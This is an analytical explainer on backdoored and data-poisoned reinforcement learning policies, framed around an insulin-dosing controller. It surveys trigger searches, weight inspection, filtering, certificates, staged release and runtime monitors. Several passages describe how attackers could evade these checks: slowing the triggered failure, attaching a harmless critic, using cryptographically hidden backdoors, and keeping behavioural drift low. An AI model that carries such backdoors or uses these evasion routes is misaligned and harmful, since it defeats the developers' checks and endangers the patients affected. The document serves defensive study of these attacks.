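A developer can search for a trigger by training a second agent to produce it. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for two-player games in which an opponent's moves activate the backdoor. It freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent to make the suspect lose. The developer needs a simulator that reports the suspect's rewards, but doesn't need access to the suspect's weights, critic or training data.

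In each attempt, the opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid robot, or 40 against a four-legged "ant". It then stays still for 50 steps while the method adds up the suspect agent's rewards, because a triggered agent may take a while to fail. The search succeeds if a humanoid falls over, or if an ant's total reward is far outside the usual range from 500 runs against an inactive opponent. Each search uses one random seed, so the developer repeats it with other seeds and flags the agent if any search succeeds.

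Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four games, and the full method classified every one correctly. With no errors in 50 agents, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Individual searches were much less reliable. Within 2,000 training iterations, their success rate was at least 11.6% for backdoored ant agents and 36.6% for backdoored humanoid agents. At 11.6%, a developer would need 25 independent searches for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. A run of 2,500 iterations took about six hours.

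The method raised no false alarms, but in three of the four games the clean agents used a simple network without memory, while the backdoored agents used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The results therefore do not show how often the method would flag a clean recurrent agent in those games.

An attacker who knows about the 50-step wait can also make the triggered agent fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues tried this on one agent in each of four games, and all four escaped detection. However, the attack became at least 19.6% less effective, and in three games the triggered agents failed barely more often than clean ones. Guo and colleagues argue that attackers therefore have little incentive to slow the failure, but they list sensitivity to adaptive attacks as a limitation and accept that a better attack might evade the search without losing its effect.

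### Using the critic to find the trigger

PolicyCleanse needs an opponent that can deliver the trigger, which a dosing controller does not have. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead searches for changes to the observation. It needs the policy, its critic and a trusted environment. It relies on a side effect of many backdoor attacks, in which the attacker's high rewards for harmful actions teach the critic to overvalue states that contain the trigger.

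BIRD looks for a small, compact change to the observation that raises the critic's estimates as much as possible. It then adds that change at every step and measures the effect on the true return:

φ = (return with the change − return without it) / largest possible difference in return

When a change raises the critic's estimates, a clean policy's return should improve or stay about the same, while a backdoored policy's return collapses. BIRD flags a policy if φ is −0.9 or lower.

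Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on five backdoored and five clean policies in each of nine scenarios. Its F1 scores were high in most of them. With only ten policies per scenario, the score of 0.909 on the Atari game Qbert means that BIRD found all five backdoors and wrongly flagged one clean policy. In a game where one humanoid tries to run past another, the score was 0.667, which a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

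The number of false alarms also varied between tests. On Space Invaders, Chen and colleagues used the same five clean policies while changing the size of the trigger in the backdoored ones. Judging by the F1 scores, the search wrongly flagged none of the clean policies in the test with the original trigger and two in the test with a slightly larger one. A developer should therefore repeat the search before rejecting a policy, and also run it on policies known to be clean, if any are available.

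The strict threshold of −0.9 can also miss serious harm. If a trigger halved a policy's return, φ would be no lower than −0.5, so BIRD would clear the policy even if it found the exact trigger. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold to avoid false alarms and recommend a different one for policies that are not close to optimal.

BIRD is also less useful when there is no critic or the critic was unaffected by the attack. Behavioural cloning produces no critic, and Kalra and colleagues planted their backdoor in data that contained no rewards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who supplies a finished policy could attach a harmless critic to it. A developer who trains the policy from a poisoned log at least has a critic that learned from the same false rewards as the policy.

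### Inspecting the network

A developer can also examine a network's weights without running the policy. The largest test of such inspection in reinforcement learning comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between clean and backdoored networks, and trigger inversion uses the network to reconstruct an input that activates the backdoor.

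The evaluators built three reinforcement learning tasks with triggers made of ordinary features. One used a lava grid and the cross-shaped trigger described earlier. In another, an agent had to remember an object while walking down a corridor, and the trigger was a pattern of wall colours. In the last, other moving objects activated the backdoor by following or flanking a wheeled robot. The evaluators planted all three backdoors by changing rewards in the training environment.

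Reese and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns give detection rates calculated from the average AUC, assuming that the scores of clean and backdoored policies follow normal distributions with equal spread.

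| Task | Policies | Detectors | Average AUC | Detection with 5% false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 94% | 82% |
| Coloured corridor | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 74% | 48% |
| Wheeled robot | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 75% | 50% |

These are good results for triggers that an ordinary performance test would probably miss. However, the averages include only detectors that met a minimum standard, and they do not separate weight analysis from trigger inversion. An AUC of 0.95 also leaves many errors if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 policies has a backdoor, and a detector flags 75% of backdoored policies and 5% of clean ones. Only about 13% of the policies it flags will have a backdoor. If it does not flag a policy, the probability that the policy has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

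Average accuracy can also hide a policy that most detectors misclassify. In the corridor task, only 5 of the 17 detectors correctly classified the policy with one trigger pattern. Detectors were also less accurate on policies that performed better in ordinary conditions, which are the ones most likely to pass a performance test. In the same task, accuracy was 95% for policies with lower clean rewards and 85% for those with higher ones, and the difference was similar for the wheeled robot.

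Weight analysis works best when the developer has reference networks for comparison. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simple version that fits a linear classifier to the weights of clean and backdoored networks, without knowledge of the trigger. A hospital could train a few dozen clean insulin controllers and a few dozen poisoned ones, but the classifier would learn the traces left by the hospital's own poisoning, and an attacker's might leave different traces. Reese and colleagues found that techniques developed for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as text.

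Weight analysis was much less effective on large networks, where the traces of poisoning were statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion worked better on them but took more computation. Neither approach solved the problem for language models. In a 2024 evaluation round on models trained to follow instructions, the submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6.

Developers can also examine a network's activations, the signals its neurons produce as it processes an input. Chen and colleagues found that BIRD's reconstructed trigger and the real one strongly activated many of the same neurons, even when the two triggers looked different. But a developer needs a candidate trigger to make this comparison, because ordinary inputs may not strongly activate those neurons. Vyas and colleagues look for unusual activations while the policy is in use, which requires no candidate trigger but can detect a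 trigger only when it appears.

A positive result from any of these searches does not prove that someone poisoned the data. Reese and colleagues report that clean networks often develop "natural Trojans", weaknesses that come from misleading patterns in ordinary training data. For example, an image classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. An attacker could exploit such a weakness like a planted backdoor, so the developer has reason to fix it either way.

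### Working back from a failure

A trigger is much easier to find once it has caused failures. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts with recordings of an agent's failed episodes. It identifies the steps that contributed most to each failure, then looks for the smallest set of input features that would lead the agent to choose the same actions. Features that keep appearing at those steps are probably part of the trigger.

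In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, twenty failed episodes were enough to reconstruct the triggers closely, with F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.998 across seven simulated environments. They then retrained the agents to act properly when the trigger was present. In the game where one humanoid tries to run past another, retraining raised the agents' win rate from 18% to 48% in an environment where the trigger sometimes appeared. Their win rate without the trigger stayed at about 50%.

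SHINE needs episodes in which the trigger appeared, though it does not need a trusted environment, so Yuan and colleagues call it a "postmortem" defence. Before deployment, it would help only if a trial happened to include the trigger. It also does not determine whether an agent has a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues suggest applying it to any agent, since it did little or no harm to the clean ones they tested. For example, a clean agent's score on Breakout fell from 27.5 to 26.3, and a clean agent's success rate in the humanoid game hardly changed.

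### Filtering the observations

A developer may be able to block a trigger without finding it. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that does this. The developer first runs the suspect policy in a trusted environment, records the states it visits, and calculates the directions in which those states vary most. These directions define a "safe subspace". When the policy is in use, the filter projects each observation onto this subspace before the policy receives it, removing everything outside the subspace.

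A test on the Atari game Boxing is a simple example of how the projection works. The policy read 32 numbers from the game's memory, one of which was always zero in normal play. The trigger set that number to 255. Because the number never varied in the clean runs, the projection returned it to zero and left the useful numbers available to the policy.

The proof makes several assumptions. The trigger must lie entirely outside the safe subspace, and the average size of triggered observations must have a limit. The policy must perform optimally without the trigger, and its action probabilities must not change too abruptly as the observation changes. With enough clean data, the filtered policy's loss of value is then, with high probability, at most

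[L / (1 − γ)²] · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

Here D is the number of values in an observation and d is the number of directions the filter keeps. Each λ is the variance of the clean states along a discarded direction, and L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change. The first term is the loss from discarding useful information, which more data cannot reduce. The second, ε, comes from estimating the subspace from a limited sample.

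The number of clean samples needed grows in proportion to D / [(1 − γ)⁴ε²], so halving ε quadruples it, and raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 625. The first term can also make the guarantee useless. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, no policy's value can exceed 100, but the first term is 10,000 times the product of L and the square root. If that product is 0.01 or more, the guarantee does not rule out the policy losing all its value.

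In practice, the filter may need far fewer samples than the theorem requires. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) uses the same assumption about triggers to protect policies that control mobile networks. Its default was 2,048 clean states, but recovery stayed at 100% with eight. A few may be enough when clean states vary in only a few directions and the trigger lies outside all of those directions.

Bharti and colleagues report good results for the filter on two Atari games, but Chen and colleagues found a large drop in score when they applied it to four. Each score is an average over five backdoored policies.

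| Game | No trigger, original | No trigger, filtered | Trigger, original | Trigger, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 142 | 8 | 140 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 238 | 19 | 325 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 4,941 | 150 | 6,180 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 932 | 146 | 853 |

The filter reduced the effect of the trigger but lowered the policies' normal scores by 46% to 63%. Chen and colleagues suspect that it distorted clean observations as well as triggered ones. They were testing the filter as a competitor to their own method, and better tuning might reduce the drop. An ordinary performance test would at least reveal this drop before deployment.

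A trigger made from ordinary features violates the filter's main assumption. If lava can appear on any square of a grid, a cross of lava differs from clean observations only in its arrangement, so a filter that preserves individual lava squares will also preserve the cross. The same would be true of a rare but valid combination of entries in a patient's record. The filter is much better suited to removing triggers in readings or pixels that hardly change in normal operation.

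### Screening the dataset

Screening is meant to remove poisoned data before a policy learns from it. There is less evidence that this works in reinforcement learning, and TrojAI did not cover it. In the study of sequence coverage described earlier, a standard anomaly detector found too few of the poisoned records to be useful.

Researchers have had more success detecting poisoning in image classifiers. With spectral methods, they train a network on the suspect data, record its internal representation of each example, and look for a group that stands out from others with the same label. Poisoned examples can form such a group because they share a trigger. A dosing log has no equivalent of correct labels, and its states and actions vary continuously, so it is less clear which records a developer should compare.

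Even an accurate screen would produce many false alarms. Suppose someone has altered 376 of the 376,310 decisions in a log the size of *Insulin4RL*, and a screen catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine decisions. It would flag about 4,060 decisions, of which only 301, or 7%, would be altered. It would miss the other 75 altered decisions, which would remain in the data.

Removing everything the screen flags could also reduce the data's coverage, because genuine records of rare patients and unusual doses are most likely to look anomalous. False records may not look anomalous. In the earlier example of a rare high dose, each altered record looked like an ordinary success.

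### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no test that runs in a reasonable amount of time can find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers supplied by a dishonest trainer. The time limit excludes trying every possible input or every possible cryptographic key.

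Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, which the attacker can add by changing the input very slightly. Someone who can only run the model cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original, whether through performance tests or a search like PolicyCleanse. Even seeing some triggered inputs would not allow the tester to create a new one.

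Someone who inspected the network itself might see the signature check, but a second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and training data. The trainer follows the normal algorithm on the correct data but secretly chooses numbers that should be random. Telling the resulting model from a clean one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for random Fourier features, a method that applies random wave functions to the input and then fits a simple classifier. They gave a similar result for a network with one hidden layer.

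These theorems show that a clean report from a detector cannot rule out every backdoor, which matters most to a developer who buys a finished policy. They concern supervised classifiers, but a reinforcement learning policy that chooses from a list of actions also maps inputs to categories, so something like the signature construction could probably work there too.

The proofs do not show that a typical poisoned policy is undetectable. Their attacker builds the model or controls the randomness used in training, whereas someone who poisons a log controls only the data and relies on the developer's algorithm to learn the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable, because spectral methods can often find them. The TrojAI detectors found most of the backdoors in their tests, although the evaluators controlled the training environment.

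A more recent theorem, from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), limits how well an attacker can hide a backdoor planted only through the labels of training examples. Such a backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If ordinary training can teach a model this rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same training.

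Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. A developer who has never seen the trigger has none, so the theorem does not guarantee that a developer can detect a backdoor before deployment. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result is more useful after an attack, when the developer may have collected examples and wants to block new versions of the same trigger. It covers poisoned human preferences as well, but not attacks that also tailor the training inputs to a secret key.

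### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A developer can try to disable a backdoor even if it might be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to do this for classifiers. In one, the developer supplies the random numbers for training and requires proof that the trainer used them correctly. This would prevent the attack on random Fourier features, but only when the developer specifies the algorithm and the outside company provides computing power. It would not help against poisoned data, because correct training on a poisoned log still produces a poisoned policy.

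Another option is to keep training the model on clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature backdoor can survive this, and Gong and colleagues found that backdoors in offline policies often did too. On Breakout, Chen and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning raised the average score under the trigger only from 8 to 11. When they used BIRD's reconstructed trigger, reset the neurons it activated most and then retrained the policies, the score rose to 269, close to the original clean score of 298. The reset was important because the reconstructed trigger was not an exact copy. In a cooperative combat game, the repaired policies won 91% of triggered games with the reset and only 7% without it.

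The developer can also add random noise to each input and combine the model's answers, which may drown out a small trigger. The noise must be larger than the attacker's changes, so the developer has to assume a limit on their size. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, and enough noise to block it might ruin normal performance. The filter designed by Bharti and colleagues also works without detecting the trigger, but it depends on an assumption about where the trigger lies rather than how large it is.

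Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely remains an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may keep part of it. A developer can test the repair against the trigger that prompted it, but there may be other triggers.

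## Deciding whether and how to deploy

No combination of these checks can rule out every backdoor, so a developer's decision about deployment depends on how much risk remains after a policy passes them and how much harm the policy could do before someone stopped it.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 2% of the policies a developer might consider are compromised. Half of these perform visibly worse, and a performance test catches 90% of them. The other half misbehave only under a trigger, and the test never catches them. The test also passes 95% of clean policies. The table applies these invented figures to 10,000 policies.

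| Type of policy | Number tested | Number that pass | Share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,800 | 9,310 | 98.8% |
| Visibly compromised | 100 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Compromised only under a trigger | 100 | 100 | 1.1% |

Passing the test lowers the chance that a policy is compromised from 2% to about 1.2%, and triggers account for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The chance that the policy has a trigger rises slightly, because the test rejects some clean policies but no triggered ones.

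A better performance test would hardly help. Even if it caught every visibly compromised policy, a policy that passed would still have about a 1.1% chance of being poisoned. Adding a trigger detector would help much more. If it flagged 75% of policies with triggers and 5% of the others, as in the earlier calculation for TrojAI's wheeled robot, the chance would fall to about 0.4% for a policy that passed both tests. However, the two tests together would reject almost 10% of clean policies.

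In practice, the starting risk is a guess. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. It also lists real attacks on a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-detection service. A developer can calculate the effect of a pass for any starting risk:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of compromised policies that pass / share of clean policies that pass)

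In the example, 55% of poisoned policies and 95% of clean ones pass, so a pass multiplies the odds of poisoning by 0.58. With the same test and the same mix of poison, a starting risk of 0.2% would fall to about 0.12%, and one of 20% to about 13%.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. If p is the chance that the policy is compromised, deployment does more good than harm on average when

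p × (harm from a compromised policy) < (1 − p) × (benefit from a clean one)

Before any test, deployment is justified if a compromised policy would do up to 49 times as much harm as a clean one would do good. Passing the performance test raises this limit to about 85 times, and passing both tests raises it to about 256 times. If the ratio for an insulin controller were 100, passing the performance test alone would not justify using it, but passing both tests would. The developer can also reduce the harm by releasing the policy gradually.

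### Guarantees that do not require finding the poison

Most of the checks described so far work only if the poison leaves a detectable sign. A robustness certificate holds even if nobody finds the poison, because it is a proof that poisoning up to a stated amount cannot change a policy's action, or lower its return, beyond a stated limit.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the training trajectories into separate parts, trains a policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents, so altering one trajectory does not move any others. An attacker who adds or removes K trajectories can therefore affect at most K of the policies.

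For example, suppose 50 policies vote on an insulin infusion, with 34 for keeping the current rate and 16 for raising it. If 8 added trajectories each switched one vote, the result would be 26 to 24 and the action would stay the same. The certificate therefore covers 8 additions or removals. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the new version may be assigned to a different part.

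A developer can calculate this margin for any state, including one that contains an unknown trigger. In principle, the system could check the margin before every action and hand the decision to a person whenever the vote was close. A wide margin shows that a limited amount of poison could not have changed the action, but the action may still be bad.

With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote protects against only about 25 changes, or 0.2% of a log with as many episodes as *Insulin4RL*. Using more parts would protect against more changes, but it would leave each policy with fewer than the roughly 273 episodes it has to learn from with 50 parts.

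COPA can also set a lower limit on return. It checks every course an episode could take if poison changed the actions decided by close votes, and uses the lowest return as the limit. This requires a finite list of actions and an environment in which the same action always has the same effect, so it would not work for patients. The number of possible courses also grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Liu and colleagues report that COPA could cover only 400 of the usual 2,000 steps in the Atari game Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout.

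Their own method avoids these restrictions by training with differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal records. It limits how much any one transition or trajectory can change the network in each update, then adds random noise. One version of the resulting guarantee is

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · [J(clean) − bδ]

Here J(clean) and J(poisoned) are the average returns from training on the clean and poisoned data, and b is the largest possible return. Poisoning can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. ε increases with the amount of poison. If δ is negligible, J(poisoned) is at least about 90% of J(clean) when ε is 0.1, and at least half when ε is 0.69.

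In Freeway, Liu and colleagues could guarantee that the loss would not exceed 50% with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In Breakout, the figures were 2.05% and 0.0075%. These percentages probably exaggerate the improvement, because COPA's must be percentages of a larger total. The datasets in the newer study contained 976 and 3,648 trajectories, and COPA's percentages would amount to less than one trajectory in either.

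Comparing individual actions is more informative. Among policies with similar scores, the average action in Freeway could withstand changes to 58.7 trajectories with the newer method and 10.1 with COPA. In Breakout, the numbers were 7.6 and 6.6.

The noise also reduces ordinary performance. At the highest noise level, the Freeway score fell from 20.1 to 16.0 before any poisoning. The guarantee is relative to that lower score, so a 50% loss would leave 8.0, about 40% of what the policy achieved without noise. A guarantee of this kind would be far too weak for insulin, because a controller that kept patients in range 80% of the time could fall to 40% without violating it.

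A developer with a suspect log has only the possibly poisoned policy, but can use the same mathematics in reverse to limit how much better the policy could have been with clean data. This limit applies to the average over many noisy training runs, so a single policy may do worse. It also applies only to the conditions in which the developer measured the return, so a limit based on ordinary episodes does not cover episodes in which the trigger appears.

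Both methods require the developer to assume a maximum amount of poison. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on their guarantee if an attacker could alter many trajectories or change the training algorithm. Neither guarantee covers online learning after release.

### Releasing a policy in stages

A staged release should start with a check of where the data came from. NIST recommends access controls and ways to verify a dataset's source and integrity. A digital signature added when a nurse records a glucose reading can show that nobody changed the reading later, but not that the meter was accurate. NIST also describes poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack discovered after deployment back to the training records responsible. If the developer has recorded who supplied each batch, it could then remove everything from the same source.

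The developer also needs test data collected by people outside the training pipeline. A small trusted dataset can help with training too. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish vetted trajectories from the rest, then gives more weight to those that resemble the vetted ones. The method does not require knowing how the attacker altered the data, but it could give too little weight to genuine records from kinds of patients missing from the vetted set. Trusted records used for training no longer provide an independent test, so the developer should reserve some for testing only.

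The next stage is shadow running, in which the policy receives live information and recommends actions but does not control anything. Staff can look for dangerous recommendations and measure how often the policy disagrees with clinicians. As with a historical log, they cannot see what the recommended doses would have done. Shadow running is also unlikely to reveal a trigger that an attacker supplies on purpose, because an attacker who activated it at this stage would do no harm and might expose the attack.

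The policy can then treat a small number of patients, at first with a clinician approving each dose. Limited exposure puts a ceiling on the damage:

largest number harmed = new patients per day × days until someone stops the policy

If a group of hospitals treated 200 new patients a day and took two days to notice a problem, an attack could harm up to 400 people. Using the policy for only a tenth of patients would reduce that maximum to 40. An attacker may wait for wide deployment, so an uneventful early stage does not rule out a backdoor. Staff still need to be able to stop the policy quickly after its use expands.

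Stopping the policy is safe only if something else can take over. For insulin, the fallback could be the hospital's existing dosing protocol. An earlier version of the policy would be a poor choice if it was trained on the same suspect log. Staff should also practise switching to the fallback during treatment.

The developer should decide before release what results would stop it. Checking the data every day and stopping at the first statistically significant bad result would cause too many false alarms. The sequential probability ratio test, a standard method for analysing data as they arrive, avoids this problem. Suppose that dangerously low glucose is acceptable in 1% of patients but not in 3%. The developer keeps a running total and updates it after each patient:

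- If the patient has dangerously low glucose, add ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10.
- If not, add ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.020.

The release stops if the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.89, and moves to the next stage if the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or about −2.25. These thresholds give roughly a 5% chance of stopping a policy with a 1% rate and a 10% chance of approving one with a 3% rate. Three cases among the first 22 patients would stop the release. With no cases, the stage would end after 111 patients, and each case would extend it by about 54.

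This test assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but a triggered attack could harm several patients at once. A second rule could stop the policy after any unexplained cluster of cases, even if the overall rate remained low.

### Monitoring the policy in use

Outcome-based rules work only after patients have come to harm. A monitor that watches the policy's actions may respond sooner. *BehaviorGuard* uses clean runs to learn the usual probability of each action, then calculates a drift score at every step:

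drift = ½ Σₖ [(pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]²

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in the clean runs. If an action's probability has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.50 adds 8 to the score. When the score stays above the 95th percentile of clean scores for five steps in a row, the monitor starts replacing the policy's actions with stored reference actions, with a probability of one half for each action.

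The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes on four Atari games. The attacker in these experiments controlled the whole training process.

| Game | No trigger | No trigger, monitored | Trigger | Trigger, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 465 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 775 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 1,673 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

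The monitor prevented almost all the harm without lowering ordinary scores. It added about 18% to running time, after 19 minutes of calibration. The Breakout result needs caution, because the monitored policy scored much higher with the trigger than the original policy did without it. The paper attributes recoveries of this kind to a regularising effect, but the stored actions may just be good moves in that game.

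Those reference actions would not transfer easily to a hospital. They depend on how many steps have passed, not on the current state, so the monitor would substitute the most common dose for that point in treatment, whatever the patient's glucose level. A hospital would need a fallback that takes the patient's current state into account.

Detection AUC was above 0.90 on all four Atari games. In three competitive games, the monitor detected 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a 1% false-alarm rate. Without a component that tracks sudden changes in the distribution of drift scores, it detected only 45% to 52%, because opponents make even a clean agent's behaviour vary. Patients would also cause a lot of normal variation.

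If a monitor raised false alarms in 1% of episodes and the trigger appeared in 1 episode in 10,000, staff would see more than 100 false alarms for every real one, even if the monitor detected 90% of triggered episodes. They might start to ignore the warnings or turn the monitor off.

*BehaviorGuard* was less consistent against attacks that did not push the policy towards a particular action. It also needs a clean baseline and may need recalibration when the policy or its environment changes. The paper leaves for future work the case of attackers who deliberately keep drift low. Waiting for five unusual steps would be too slow for an insulin controller if a single dose could be fatal, so the controller should also have a fixed maximum dose.

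### When a validation result expires

A validation result applies only to the weights and conditions tested. Retraining produces a different policy, even if the data have hardly changed. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the trigger reduced return more after data deletion and retraining than before.

Continuous updating is a particular risk. In each of the real incidents that NIST lists, attackers supplied poisoned data after the first release and relied on the system to learn from it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in 2016 after less than 24 hours. Testing the original model more carefully could not have revealed the poison, because the attackers had not supplied it yet.

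A change to the policy's weights is a reason to repeat the whole validation process, including trigger searches and robustness certificates. Even if the weights stay the same, a new glucose sensor, a change in the data-preparation software or a different group of patients can change how the policy performs, so the developer should test it under the new conditions and recalibrate any monitor. If the policy will keep learning after deployment, the developer should also rehearse that learning before release and retest frozen copies at regular intervals.

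COPA's method of dividing the data could reduce the retraining needed for some updates. If the developer deletes a contributor's trajectories, only the policies trained on the parts that contained them need retraining. The policies' combined vote may still change, so it needs a new test.

Developers can also prevent accidental use of an untested version by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights and software and configuring the system to run only what matches it. This would not reveal poison already present in the approved version.

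### What official guidance requires

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences. The March 2025 edition is still current, apart from minor corrections. It describes known methods but does not set a pass mark for a policy.

NIST's assessment of performance tests broadly matches the evidence from reinforcement learning. NIST says that standard performance measures can usually detect poisoning that damages a whole model, but that preventing the damage during training may be preferable. It describes targeted poisoning, which affects only a small number of cases, as "notoriously challenging to defend against". Differential privacy can help, but NIST warns that it may reduce accuracy. NIST also notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, so a developer cannot assume that they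 will work on a dosing policy.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires appropriate measures against data poisoning, and Article 9 requires testing before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Neither article specifies how much poisoning a system must withstand or how a developer should test for unknown triggers.

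These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. An insulin controller regulated as a medical device would probably belong to the second group. According to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the Act keeps its risk-based approach and the main changes concern deadlines and supervision.

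Robots may be subject to different rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, explains that machinery will no longer come under the Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add the corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation.
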